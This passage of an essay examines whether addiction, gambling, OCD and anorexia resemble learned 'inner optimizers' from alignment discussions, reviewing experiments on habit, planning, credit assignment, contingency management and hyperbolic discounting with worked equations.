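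Ersche and colleagues looked for the same shift in people in 2016. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, an annotated edition of their paper, describes how they compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 who had no history of chronic drug or alcohol abuse. Participants learned to earn points towards money and to avoid electric shocks, and then the experimenters devalued some of the outcomes. After long training with rewards, the cocaine users were more likely than the others to keep responding for points that no longer counted. Long training in avoiding shocks didn't have this effect, so the cocaine users weren't more habitual in everything they did.

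As de Wit and colleagues pointed out, a person who fails these tests may have strong habits or may be bad at planning. An experiment on rats suggests that cocaine can damage planning. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight caused by self-administration* used a task in which rats first learn that one neutral cue follows another, then learn that the second cue predicts a reward. Normal rats then respond to the first cue too, although it has never come with a reward, because they can put the two facts together. Rats that had taken cocaine and then gone four weeks without it didn't do this properly, and a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor restored the ability. If people are affected similarly, some of what looks like a strong drug habit may be a weakened ability to work out consequences.

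Lee Hogarth, a psychologist, argued in 2020 that addiction is mainly excessive *goal-directed* choice of the drug, especially under distress. He pointed out that many of the animal experiments offer one lever and nothing else worth doing, which makes automatic behaviour more likely. When people choose between alcohol and food in the laboratory, more dependent people choose alcohol more often. Putting participants in a bad mood also makes them choose alcohol more often, particularly if they say they drink to cope. On this view, people drink because they correctly predict that a drink will bring relief. For example, a planner who values relief at 3 on a bad evening and 0 on a good one, and tomorrow's hangover at −2, will drink only on bad evenings.

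*Computational analysis of probabilistic reversal learning deficits in male subjects* (Bağci, Düsmez and colleagues, 2022) also raises doubts about the habit account. In the study, 28 men in treatment for alcohol use disorder and 27 other men chose repeatedly between two symbols. One symbol was usually correct, and every so often the two swapped roles. Inflexible patients should have stuck with the old symbol for longer after a swap, but the patients didn't make significantly more errors of this kind. Instead, they tended to abandon a symbol that had just been correct. A model of their choices suggested that they learned faster from negative feedback than the other men and chose less consistently.

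They were somewhat more likely to stay with a symbol after several failures in a row, so the result doesn't clearly support either side. The task also used smiling and sad faces instead of alcohol, and someone who chooses erratically between symbols could still be rigid about drinking.

The simplest objection to the habit account is that addicts can do unfamiliar things to get drugs. Redish gives the example of an addict who robs a convenience store to buy drugs, which can't be a well-practised routine unless he robs stores regularly. Even in 2004, Redish wrote that addicts "have very flexible methods of finding drugs", and he meant the actions in his model to include more than simple movements. He also cites the argument that craving requires planning, since people crave something in particular and so must expect it. But people can relapse without craving, and habit might explain those relapses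 better. The same person can probably plan how to get a drug and then take it out of habit.

### Small payments for staying clean

*Contingency management*, a treatment that rewards patients each time a urine test shows they haven't used drugs, reduces drug use. If drug-seeking were purely automatic, a small payment next week shouldn't affect it much. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) describes a programme in which the first clean sample earned a $2.50 voucher and each further one earned $1.50 more than the last, so a patient who stayed clean for a month was getting about $16 a sample. In other programmes, a clean sample earns a draw for a prize, with a 68% chance of something worth about $1 and a 0.4% chance of something worth about $100.

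The puzzle is why such small amounts work. A voucher makes the drug more expensive, because taking the drug means losing the voucher. Economists often describe how purchases Q fall as the price C rises with a curve such as

$$Q = L\,C^{\,b}\,e^{-aC},$$

where L, a and b are numbers fitted to people's answers. Purchases hardly change at low prices and drop quickly once the price is high enough. Regier and Redish took a curve based on how much cocaine regular users said they would buy at different prices. They assumed that a patient had been spending $99 a day, or about 20 units at $5 each. Losing a $2.50 voucher then adds only 13 cents to the price of a unit, and the curve predicts that he would use 1.6% less. Even at the end of the first month it predicts a fall of only 17%.

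They compared such predictions with the results of 27 studies. In 21 of them, the treatment worked better than predicted, and the typical prediction was less than half the observed effect. They suggest that the voucher gives users two definite options to compare, where otherwise they would only ask themselves whether to take the drug, and that comparing the options engages planning.

This comparison is rough. The curve came from cocaine users, while the treatments were for several drugs. People in treatment also have other reasons to stop and may be getting other help. So the excess effect could have causes besides planning, though the effect is still hard to explain if the drug's value has grown far beyond that of everything else.

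Experiments on rats give some support to the idea that an animal's apparent preference depends on how it is tested. Rats will usually work harder for cocaine than for saccharin when each dose requires twice as many lever presses as the last, so that the eleventh requires 1,024. When Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same kind of rats a choice between two levers, one for cocaine and one for saccharin, most consistently chose saccharin. A minority chose cocaine, and these were also the rats that would cross an electrified floor to get it.

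Treatment can also improve planning directly. When therapists help drug users imagine specific events in their future, the users tend to care more about later rewards and take fewer drugs. Researchers don't yet know whether caring more about later rewards causes the drop in drug use. The treatment supplies no new reward, so it seems to work by changing what people consider when they choose. The psychologist Marc Lewis argues in *Dopamine and the Neural “Now”* (2011) that addiction can be a matter of choice and still have a neural explanation, because dopamine makes the immediate option stand out when people choose.

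### Gambling without a drug

A gambler takes nothing that forces up his dopamine, so D is zero in Redish's 2004 model. The model would therefore predict that he learns that a slot machine's value is negative and stops playing. Many gamblers don't stop, so if gambling counts as an addiction, addiction doesn't require a directly corrupted dopamine signal.

Redish and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2007. In most models of learning, the learner already knows which situation he is in, but outside the laboratory he has to work this out. In their model, a win raises the value of the current situation, while a loss can make the learner decide that he was in a different one. He might conclude that the machine had just paid out to someone else, or that he lost because he changed seats. The loss then doesn't lower the value of the situation in which he won.

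For example, suppose a game costs $1, and a player has a one in ten chance of winning back his dollar plus $8. On average he loses 10 cents per game:

$$0.1 \times 8 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.1.$$

If he puts half of his losses down to other situations, the games that still count look very different:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 8 - 0.45 \times 1}{0.1 + 0.45} \approx 0.64.$$

The gambler now seems to be making 64 cents a game, although every win and loss registered correctly at the time. The model also helps explain why gamblers often had a large early win, rationalize their losses and believe they can influence chance events. Surprising wins and near misses especially affected its simulated players.

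This is a fault in the gambler's beliefs. He wants to win money and plans accordingly, but he is wrong about when he wins. It is also an inner alignment failure in Byrnes's sense, caused by wrong credit assignment. But gambling involves more than false beliefs. Some gamblers know the odds well, and unpredictable wins may be exciting in themselves.

### What the five questions show

| Question | Drug use | Gambling |
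|---|---|---|
| Was the goal learned? | Yes, though the drug's first effects may be innately rewarding | Partly: people learn the games, but the thrill of winning may be innate |
| Does the person find new means? | Yes, as in the robbery | Presumably, if he goes to another casino when one bans him |
| Does it stop when the outcome loses value? | Mixed: rats often persist, and Ersche's cocaine users persisted for points | Unclear, because we may not know what outcome the gambler is after |
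| Does it persist when reward stops? | Unclear, because the drug usually goes on producing its effects | Often it persists through losses, but occasional wins continue |
| Does it prevent its own correction? | Sometimes, but many users also seek treatment | Sometimes, by explaining away losses |

The fourth question is hard to answer from relapse alone. Someone who relapses after five clean years has kept the goal without reward, but he hasn't had a chance to learn that the drug is no longer rewarding. A fairer test would be to let him take the drug while a medicine blocked its effects and see whether he lost interest.

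The fifth, preventing correction, is no better as a guide. A man who lies to his doctor to protect his supply fits it, but the same man may hand his bank card to his sister on payday so that he can't buy the drug. If the lie is evidence of an optimizer that wants the drug, the bank card is equally good evidence of one that doesn't. A simpler explanation is that he wants both to use the drug and to quit, and plans for whichever seems more important at the time.

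### Which explanation fits best

Cocaine clearly corrupts the dopamine signal, since it raises dopamine whether or not the user expected it. But the blocking experiments count against the claim that this makes the drug's value grow without limit in most users, and gambling addiction can develop without such corruption. Habit probably explains why a smoker notices that he has lit a cigarette only after the first puff, but it can't explain how he finds a tobacconist in a city he has never visited.

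A learned goal pursued by ordinary planning explains the tobacconist, the robbery and much of the response to vouchers. It is compatible with the other explanations, because something has to give the goal its high value. That may be a corrupted signal in one person, and relief from misery or a false belief about the odds in another. Redish and colleagues concluded in 2008 that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, and that treatment should depend on which of them is active in a given patient. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* adds that models based on dopamine errors neglect the psychological and social causes of drug use, which a planner could take into account but a faulty signal couldn't.

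The remaining possibility is that learning has built a separate optimizer that searches for ways to get drugs. To justify adding it, we would need evidence that one planner with a strong desire can't explain. One test would be to observe a user whose ordinary planning is overloaded, for instance by stress or a demanding mental task. If there is only one planner, he should fall back on familiar ways of getting the drug. If he kept inventing new ones while unable to plan anything else, that would be much better evidence of a second optimizer than the strength of his craving.

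## Obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia nervosa

Scholl listed OCD and anorexia nervosa alongside addiction as possible inner alignment failures. Neither OCD nor anorexia requires a drug that acts on the brain's training signal, so if a learned goal has gone wrong in these disorders, the cause must be experience, an inborn vulnerability or both.

Someone with OCD has *obsessions*, which are intrusive thoughts such as the suspicion that the front door is unlocked, and *compulsions*, which are repeated actions such as going back to check. *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways* reports that 2.5% to 3% of people are diagnosed with OCD. Most patients know that their fears are exaggerated and wish they could stop. People with anorexia eat too little to stay healthy, and many defend this, insisting that they are well and that the people trying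 to help them are the problem.

Compulsions are usually ego-dystonic (at odds with how patients see themselves and what they want), while the pursuit of thinness in anorexia is often ego-syntonic (consistent with these). This difference alone doesn't show which disorder involves a learned optimizer, but it affects what patients do when offered help, and their behavior then is more informative.

### Compulsions as habits

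*Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* traces the habit account of OCD to Graybiel and Rauch, who pointed out in 2000 that the brain regions implicated in OCD resemble those then thought to produce habits. On this account, touching a doorknob triggers a man's hand-washing whether or not he thinks it will do any good.

Claire Gillan and her colleagues reported the first direct test in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (2011). They asked 21 patients with OCD and 30 other people to open boxes on a screen by pressing a left or right key. The fruit pictured on each box indicated which key to press, and pressing the correct key revealed another fruit inside, worth points. The patients learned which keys to press about as well as the other participants.

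The experimenters then announced that two of the six prizes would now lose people points, and showed the boxes in quick succession. Twenty patients and 20 others were told to press only for the prizes still worth having. The patients pressed for 64% of the boxes with unwanted prizes, and the others for 40%. Both groups pressed about equally often for the good prizes, so the patients weren't simply pressing more for everything. Patients with more severe symptoms were worse at telling the good prizes from the unwanted ones (r = −0.56).

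Pressing for a bad prize looks like habit, but people might also do it because they don't remember what is in the box. When the experimenters asked which fruit each box contained, patients scored an average of 0.78 out of 2, against 1.43 for the others, although they remembered the keys nearly as well. One patient, who had lived with OCD for 31 years, said he had tried to keep track of everything at first, but it was too much, so he "just focused on getting the buttons right". That sounds more like a decision about how to cope with a difficult game than a habit he couldn't control.

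Gillan and her colleagues wrote that their data imply only that weak goal-directed control leaves patients more dependent on the habits they have, not that patients form habits unusually easily. They also couldn't rule out an effect of medication, which 19 of the 21 patients were taking.

Compulsions are mostly attempts to prevent something bad, so a test with unpleasant outcomes is more relevant. In *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014), 25 patients and 25 people without the disorder learned to avoid electric shocks in the disconnected-electrode task that de Wit and colleagues later used with students. After three practice trials with each warning signal, the patients did as well as the others. After another 30, they responded more often than the others to the warning of a shock that could no longer come. Practice had no such effect on de Wit's students, so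 the patients seem to differ in some way.

Patients rated a shock as no more likely than the other group did, and their skin showed no greater sign of arousal. But people who kept responding tended to report an urge to do so. According to *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, many patients later explained their responses with remarks such as "I thought I might still be shocked", which contradicted their ratings.

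Defenders of the habit account think that the urge comes first and the patient then invents a fear to explain it. Cognitive behavioural therapy usually takes the opposite view, summarized in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, that compulsions serve a concrete goal, such as avoiding harm. Work by Vaghi and colleagues, described in *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task*, also supports the habit account. Their patients were slow to change their behaviour when an action stopped making a difference, even though they reported that the action mattered less.

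### Habit, weak planning or a bad goal

*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* again found excessive avoidance habits in patients, but also unusually high activity in the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum that seems to matter more for planning than for habit. The researchers therefore suggest that the fault lies in planning, and that habits may build up in patients at a normal rate.

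*Failure Modes of the Will*, a commentary on the study, also considers whether the patients kept responding because they were pursuing a maladaptive goal, which is the possibility closest to a misaligned optimizer. It finds this hard to reconcile with the patients' understanding of the situation, which was as good as anyone's. But a person with accurate beliefs can still have an odd goal, such as pressing the pedal for its own sake, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a habit. The pedal was always available, so the experiment didn't show whether the patients would have looked for another way to respond without it.

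Researchers have used larger studies to test whether weak planning is specific to OCD. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, had people from the general population play the two-step task online and fill in questionnaires. Among the first 548 people, an increase of one standard deviation in OCD symptoms went with 14% less model-based learning. Depression and anxiety showed no such relationship. The OCD result was barely statistically significant, but it held up in a second sample of 1,413 people. In that sample, impulsivity, alcohol addiction and eating disorders were also linked to less model-based learning, with the strongest link for eating disorders.

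They then looked for patterns in the answers to all 209 questions. Symptoms of OCD, addiction and eating disorders tended to occur together, forming a dimension they called "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought". Scoring one standard deviation higher on this dimension was associated with 17% less model-based learning, a stronger association than for any single questionnaire. These results are correlational, and people who misunderstand the rules of this task can also appear to be weak planners.

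*Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* tested 285 patients with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. Worse planning was associated with high compulsivity scores but not with a diagnosis of OCD, so it seems to be a vulnerability that several disorders share. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, suggests that this weakness makes people more likely to fall back on habits, and that the two explanations therefore complement each other.

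*Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* found that patients relied more on habit than other people when they played the two-step task for rewards, but not when they played to avoid losses. This result is awkward for the habit account, because we would expect the opposite if compulsions are avoidance habits. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (2025) describes a method that may provide more evidence about avoidance by replacing the shocks with unpleasant sounds such as human screams. Researchers can run it remotely, so they should be able to test many more than 25 patients.

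### How relief can reward worrying

Almost everyone occasionally wonders whether they locked the door. The habit account explains less well why some people keep taking such thoughts seriously. In 2022, Yuki Sakai, Yutaka Sakai and their colleagues proposed an explanation based on how the brain assigns credit for a good or bad result to a person's recent actions.

According to Business Standard's report on the study, results often come after a delay, so a reinforcement learner keeps a memory trace of each recent action, which fades with time. When a surprise comes, the learner credits or blames each action in proportion to what is left of its trace. Ideally, the traces fade at the same speed for good and bad surprises. In the researchers' simulations, agents learned compulsive behaviour when the traces for bad surprises faded much faster.

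We can write the change in the value Q of an action taken k steps before a prediction error δ as

$$\Delta Q = \begin{cases} \alpha\, \nu_+^{\,k}\, \delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ \alpha\, \nu_-^{\,k}\, \delta & \text{if } \delta < 0, \end{cases}$$

where α is the learning rate, and ν<sub>+</sub> and ν<sub>−</sub> are the fractions of the trace that survive each step.

For example, a man lying in bed wonders whether he locked the front door. He could let the thought pass, but he starts to worry about it. One step later he feels worse, which is an error of −1. He goes downstairs, finds the door locked and feels relieved, which is an error of +1, two steps after he began to worry. If both fractions are 0.8, the worrying changes in value by an amount proportional to

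$$-0.8 + 0.8^2 = -0.16,$$

so he becomes slightly less likely to worry next time. If the fraction for bad surprises is only 0.1, the sum becomes

$$-0.1 + 0.8^2 = 0.54.$$

Relief reinforces checking in both cases, but for the man with unbalanced traces, worrying also becomes more attractive, so he learns to start the cycle. He will worry more and therefore check more, losing sleep and ending up no better off each time. He may understand all this and still do it, because the learning doesn't depend on what he can explain.

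To test the theory, the researchers had 45 patients and 168 other people play a computer game with monetary rewards and penalties, according to Medical Dialogues' *Reinforcement and punishment learning helpful in explaining OCD*. The patients' choices suggested that their traces faded much faster for bad surprises than for good ones, as the theory predicts. Drugs that enhance serotonin, which doctors usually try first for OCD, seemed to restore the balance. But the researchers inferred these traces by fitting a model to choices about money, so the results can't show that unbalanced traces caused anyone's compulsions.

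This theory may also be compatible with the findings about weak planning. *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways* simulates an agent with two learning systems. One predicts which situations will follow from the current one, as in the successor representation, and learns mainly from outcomes that are better than expected. The other is a simple habit learner that learns mainly from outcomes that are worse than expected. In these simulations, the agent can develop the same cycle of obsession and compulsion, and it also looks like a weaker planner on the two-step task.

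### Losing confidence in the lock

The man in bed may also get up again because he no longer trusts what he knows about the door. Fradkin, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) propose in *Doubting what you already know* that people with OCD symptoms are too uncertain about *state transitions*, meaning how one situation leads to the next. This uncertainty would lead them to rely too little on the past and react too strongly to new evidence.

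Suppose the man has just seen that the door is locked, and thinks there is a chance h in each minute that it will change from locked to unlocked or back. After t minutes, his confidence that it is locked should be

$$P(\text{locked}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + (1 - 2h)^t\big].$$

If h is 0.001, he is still 99% sure after ten minutes. If it is 0.05, he is only 67% sure, and it makes sense to check again. Looking at the lock reassures him, but his confidence soon fades.

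*Obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a review of contamination fears and their treatment, applies the theory to washing. A man who has touched a doorknob can't see whether his hands are free of germs. He has to rely on knowing that one wash is enough, and if he can't, he washes again.

Fradkin and colleagues tested people with high and low levels of OCD symptoms on a task in which the link between a cue and its outcome sometimes reversed. They modeled each person's choices to estimate how uncertain they were about such changes, and found that people who were more uncertain tended to have more symptoms.

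If uncertainty drives compulsive checking, OCD is a case of sound goals with faulty beliefs, and the patient who said "I thought I might still be shocked" was telling the truth. But patients in the 2014 experiment rated shocks as no more likely than other people did. Perhaps they could be confident about an electrode that a scientist had unplugged in front of them but not about a lock at home. Or uncertainty may drive checking in some patients, while habit drives it in others.

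### Touching the doorknob without washing

The standard psychological treatment for OCD is *exposure and response prevention*. For example, a patient who fears contamination touches a doorknob and then resists the urge to wash. *Mapping Compulsivity* reports that this reduces the compulsions, and that the urge and the obsessive thoughts also fade. The three theories explain this success differently.

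On the habit account, the patient is weakening the link between the doorknob and washing. If patients invent obsessions to explain their urges, it also makes sense that the obsessions fade along with the urges. But this result doesn't rule out the usual explanation, because patients also discover during treatment that nothing terrible happens.

On the credit assignment account, preventing the compulsion removes the relief that had been rewarding the worry. In the numerical example, only the bad surprise remains. Each time, worrying would lose value in proportion to 0.8 with balanced traces, but only 0.1 with the patient's unbalanced ones, so he unlearns it eight times more slowly. NAIST (2022), the Japanese institute where some of the researchers work, says that patients with highly unbalanced traces may not respond to behavioural therapy alone. If so, a test of this balance might one day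 show who also needs medication.

On Fradkin's account, the patient has to learn that it is safe not to wash, which is hard for him because he relies too little on past experience. We would expect him to need a lot of repetition and to benefit from practice in trusting what he learned at the previous session. Researchers could compare this prediction with NAIST's by measuring both uncertainty and trace imbalance before treatment and seeing which better predicts who improves.

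If an optimizer were searching for ways to wash, preventing one ritual should lead the patient to invent another. Therapists do watch for substitutes, such as asking a relative for reassurance, because some patients look for them, but wanting relief from anxiety would be enough to explain this behavior. Patients also go to therapy to stop washing, which is hard to reconcile with such an optimizer.

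*Human orbitofrontal neural activity is linked to obsessive-compulsive behavioral dynamics* (Nho, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fast rhythm in the right orbitofrontal cortex tracked patients' distress when researchers provoked their OCD symptoms. Electrical stimulation deeper in the brain, in the lower part of the basal ganglia, reduced both the rhythm and the distress. Hattori and colleagues found evidence in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice of a fast learning process that was itself learned. But activity that tracks distress could simply be part of the distress, and it doesn't show that anything in the orbitofrontal cortex is ranking possible actions.

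### Scholl's "optimizer for thinness"

Later in the discussion, Scholl said he chose anorexia because it felt natural to him to think of an "optimizer for thinness" arising in the brain and sometimes becoming so powerful that people pursue thinness at the expense of almost everything else. He said he wasn't confident in this model.

He had chosen anorexia partly because it can kill, and he was looking for catastrophic failures, by which he meant fatal ones. Another commenter asked whether he meant people starving to death, which the commenter understood to be very rare. The commenter said that people with anorexia do have a high death rate, but that many of the deaths are suicides, and an abrupt suicide doesn't seem to follow from wanting to be thin. The commenter compared the suicide rate to that of people with schizophrenia, a condition nobody had suggested as an example.

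Scholl replied that he meant deaths from the physical damage caused by eating too little. The commenter was willing to accept this as a reasonable but weak claim, and suggested that if anorexia was a good example because its goal was so clear, perhaps Scholl should drop the requirement that the failure be catastrophic.

*Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making* (Foerde, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes the mortality of anorexia as high and attributes much of it to severe, persistent restriction of food. Suicide is also a major cause of death in anorexia, so the overall death rate doesn't measure how single-mindedly people pursue thinness.

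Even deaths from food restriction are weak evidence about what is happening in the brain. A habit, an overwhelming fear or a learned optimizer could each lead a person to keep eating too little despite the danger.

### How people with anorexia choose food

Experiments on food choice are more useful here. *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa*, a systematic review, describes the usual task, in which people rate pictures of foods for taste and healthiness, then choose between each food and the same neutral food. The review found eight studies of acutely ill patients, most of them from one research group. Overall, patients chose high-fat foods less often than healthy people did.

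In 2015, Karin Foerde and colleagues had women do this task in a brain scanner. The dorsal, or upper, striatum was more involved in the choices of patients with anorexia than in those of healthy women. Steinglass and Walsh (2016), in *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa*, treat such results as evidence that restriction becomes a habit. A young woman might start dieting deliberately and enjoy the compliments. After much repetition, she avoids certain foods automatically, even after the compliments have turned into concern. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa*, a review of this research, counts ten studies that report this shift from goals to habits.

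The scans are weaker support for this than they seem. The dorsal striatum contains circuits for both planning and habit, and much of the work on food choice concerns one part of it, the caudate nucleus. In the OCD study, researchers took unusual caudate activity as a sign of a problem with planning. The same kind of activity can't be evidence of habit in one disorder and of a planning problem in the other unless something else distinguishes the two cases.

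*Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. The study compared how patients and healthy people make decisions, using models in which evidence for each option builds up until the person commits to one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, patients used much the same process as healthy people, both when choosing food and when making simple judgments about what they saw, though some differences in brain activity remained. The researchers concluded that the important difference is probably in how patients value the foods before comparing them.

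A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that evidence builds up at an average rate v until it reaches a threshold of 1 in favour of a rich dessert or −1 in favour of a neutral food. With random noise of standard size, the chance of choosing the dessert is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2v}}, \qquad v = w_{\text{taste}}\,\Delta_{\text{taste}} + w_{\text{health}}\,\Delta_{\text{health}},$$

where each Δ is the dessert's advantage in taste or healthiness and each w is how much the person cares about it. Let the dessert be better in taste by 1 and worse in healthiness by 1. Someone who gives taste a weight of 1 and healthiness 0.3 will choose the dessert about 80% of the time. Someone with the weights the other way round will choose it about 20% of the time. The same decision process produces both results.

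This fits a learned goal pursued by ordinary decision-making better than it fits a reflex. But it isn't evidence of planning, because a habit learner could compare two values stored long ago in the same way.

The foods themselves may also have become less appealing. *When tasty becomes threatening*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which patients rated food as less pleasant than healthy people did, and several others that found altered brain responses to food cues. In the thread, Scholl mentioned that anorexia sometimes makes food repulsive even to people who are dying and don't want to feel that way. He wondered whether the prefrontal cortex might somehow have changed what the dopamine system treats as rewarding. But the repulsion could also come from a learned fear of eating, or from the effects of starvation.

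### What starvation and genes contribute

In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, healthy men who had volunteered to be underfed became irritable, withdrawn and preoccupied with food, although they had not started with any wish to be thin. Some of the rigidity and isolation of people with anorexia may therefore result from eating too little. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction* also reports nine reviews in which persistent restriction was associated with possible changes in the connections between brain regions that regulate habits.

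This could create a vicious circle in which restricting food makes a person more rigid and anxious, which makes it harder for her to eat. The circle would continue even if no part of her brain were searching for ways to keep her thin.

Starvation can't fully explain anorexia. Many people remain afraid of gaining weight after their physical health has recovered, and relapse is common. Most people who go hungry don't develop anorexia. Twin studies indicate that genes account for a substantial part of the difference in risk between people, and genetic research links that risk to metabolism as well as to other psychiatric disorders. Genes might affect how anxious someone is about change or how her body responds to hunger. Such inherited traits may determine whether a goal of thinness learned from experience becomes established.

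If an optimizer for thinness caused the illness, patients who were well nourished again should still want to be thin just as strongly, and be just as good at finding ways to achieve it. If starvation maintained the illness, the desire should weaken once they were well nourished. Following patients through recovery could help distinguish these possibilities, provided researchers measured the desire separately from how patients ate, since hospitals control much of their eating.

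### Which of the two looks more like a learned optimizer

| Question | OCD | Anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| Was the goal learned? | Partly: people learn what to fear and which rituals bring relief, but avoiding harm is innate | Partly: thinness is a learned ideal, but genes and starvation affect its hold |
| Does the person find new means? | Sometimes, as when a man who may not check the door asks his wife to | Often, when other people try to intervene |
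| Does it stop when the outcome loses value? | Less readily than in other people, at least in the laboratory | Unclear: people often continue after reaching their original aim |
| Does it persist when reward stops? | Unclear, because each compulsion may still bring relief | Unclear, because pride or relief may replace the compliments |
| Does it prevent its own correction? | Not usually: many patients seek help to stop | Often: many resist treatment, though others ask for it |

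Anorexia fits the strict hypothesis better, mainly because of the second and last rows. Someone with anorexia who argues with her doctor or changes her plans when her family starts to watch her seems to be pursuing a goal and using her intelligence to protect it. A habit of skipping dessert doesn't explain that behavior.

But people normally treat things they value this way. A committed vegetarian reads menus in advance, finds something to eat in unfamiliar towns and resists her uncle's attempts to change her mind. As with addiction, one planner with a strong desire could explain both the vegetarian's behaviour and the pursuit of thinness. The evidence supports the view that a learned goal becomes dangerously strong in some people, partly through habit, fear and starvation.

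In Byrnes's looser sense of inner misalignment, OCD may be the better example. If a man learns to value worrying because relief follows it, he has credited the relief to the wrong step, which is one of the causes Byrnes lists. For anorexia, the answer depends on whether eating is still rewarding. If a woman expects a meal to be awful but it would bring her reward, her value function is wrong. If the illness has changed her innate responses so that eating is punishing, her value function may be accurate, and the mismatch is between her reward and what her body needs. Her ratings of how pleasant food is can't settle this, because they measure pleasure, not reward. A better test would be to measure her prediction errors as she eats, which should be positive if she has been underestimating the meal.

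## Internal conflict

A single planner with a strong desire can explain much of what people with addictions and anorexia do, but not why they often want to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1980 that people sometimes act as though they had two selves, one that wants clean lungs and a long life and another that adores tobacco. Internal Family Systems and shard theory explain such conflicts by dividing the mind into parts. But a single optimizer could also produce them if it received several kinds of reward, or if it valued the same reward differently as the reward got closer.

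### How one rule produces successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that delay alone can split a person in this way. He thinks people value a future reward by a *hyperbolic* rule,

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD},$$

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a woman can have 50 on a certain date or 100 five days later.

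| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers to wait for the 100. Four days before the 50 is due, the two are worth the same to her, and after that she prefers the 50. She has learned nothing, and her rule for valuing rewards hasn't changed. This couldn't happen if she discounted at a constant rate, with V = Aδ<sup>D</sup>, because the 100 would always be worth 2δ<sup>5</sup> times as much as the 50.

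*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) reviews the evidence for hyperbolic discounting. People who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three years often didn't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. Pigeons also reverse their preferences, and will peck a key to avoid being offered a tempting choice later. If pigeons can do this without containing rival agents, a gambler who blocks a poker site in the morning needn't contain them either.

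Ainslie calls the processes that seek different rewards *interests*. An alcoholic's interest in staying sober and his interest in getting drunk tonight may both favour keeping his job, but they conflict over whether he drinks tonight. A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* describes a drinker, Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them in the afternoon. Foxall (2016), in *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems*, says such interests can be modelled either as subagents that are all active at once or as successive selves, each of which controls the person for a while and inherits the results of what earlier selves did. The hyperbolic discounting rule requires only successive selves.

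These selves can bargain, although they never meet. Ainslie illustrates this with a smoker who is trying to quit but craves a cigarette. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she did now, she might as well have the cigarette. If the angel told her instead that she would never smoke again after today, she might as well have it then too, since one cigarette would do little harm. Refusing it seems worth the effort only if her future smoking is in doubt. Ainslie concludes that she treats her present choice as a precedent, a sign of how she is likely to choose in future. A *personal rule*, such as "I don't smoke", puts all the later benefits of not smoking at stake in each choice.

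The shape of the hyperbolic curve makes this possible. Ainslie considers four rewards of 10, with the first 10 days away and the others following at 10-day intervals. If k is 0.9, their combined value is

$$\frac{10}{10} + \frac{10}{19} + \frac{10}{28} + \frac{10}{37} \approx 2.15.$$

If a constant discount rate also gives the first reward a value of 1, the four together are worth only 1.11. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first but then flattens, so distant rewards still add something. Two days before the 50 is due, the woman values it at 16.7 and the 100 at 12.5. But if she expects the same choice every ten days and decides on the next five together, the smaller rewards are worth 25.4 and the larger ones 26.3, so she waits.

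Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested this with students, who chose between smaller, earlier amounts of money and larger, later ones. Many more students waited for the larger amounts when they made five choices at once than when they made them one at a time. Another group chose one at a time but were told that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, and their patience fell in between. The results were similar with pizza. Rats also became more patient when one choice settled their next three servings of sugar water, so adding up later rewards doesn't seem to require understanding precedents.

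A bundle can still fail. If the 50 is available immediately, even ten choices taken together aren't enough to make the woman wait. She may also decide that today is an exception, as when someone who has given up drinking makes one for New Year's Eve and then another for his birthday. Ainslie thinks such exceptions explain why people find it easier to give up cigarettes than to keep to a diet, since the line between some smoking and none is clear, but everyone has to eat. Hunger probably explains at least as much of the difference.

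Ainslie admits that direct evidence of this bargaining is hard to get, and thinks the best argument for it may be that it requires few assumptions. It requires fewer than a theory with a separate optimizer for each desire. He thinks people are born impatient and have to learn patience, so if learning produced either self, it produced the prudent one. Both selves can use the same planner.

### Whether the brain contains rival valuers

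Many economists prefer to explain the same reversals with two valuers that operate at once, one impatient and one patient. A version that McClure and colleagues used in 2007 adds their valuations together:

$$V = A\,\big[\omega\,\beta^{D} + (1 - \omega)\,\delta^{D}\big].$$

Here β is small, so the impatient valuer gives almost no value to anything more than a few days away. The patient one uses δ, which is close to 1, and ω sets how much each contributes. Suppose β is 0.3, δ is 0.95 and ω is 0.5. Ten days before the 50 becomes available, it is worth 15 and the 100 is worth 23. On the day it becomes available, it is worth 50 and the 100 is worth 39. The person's preference switches from the 100 to the 50, even though the impatient valuer always ranks the 50 higher and the patient one always ranks the 100 higher.

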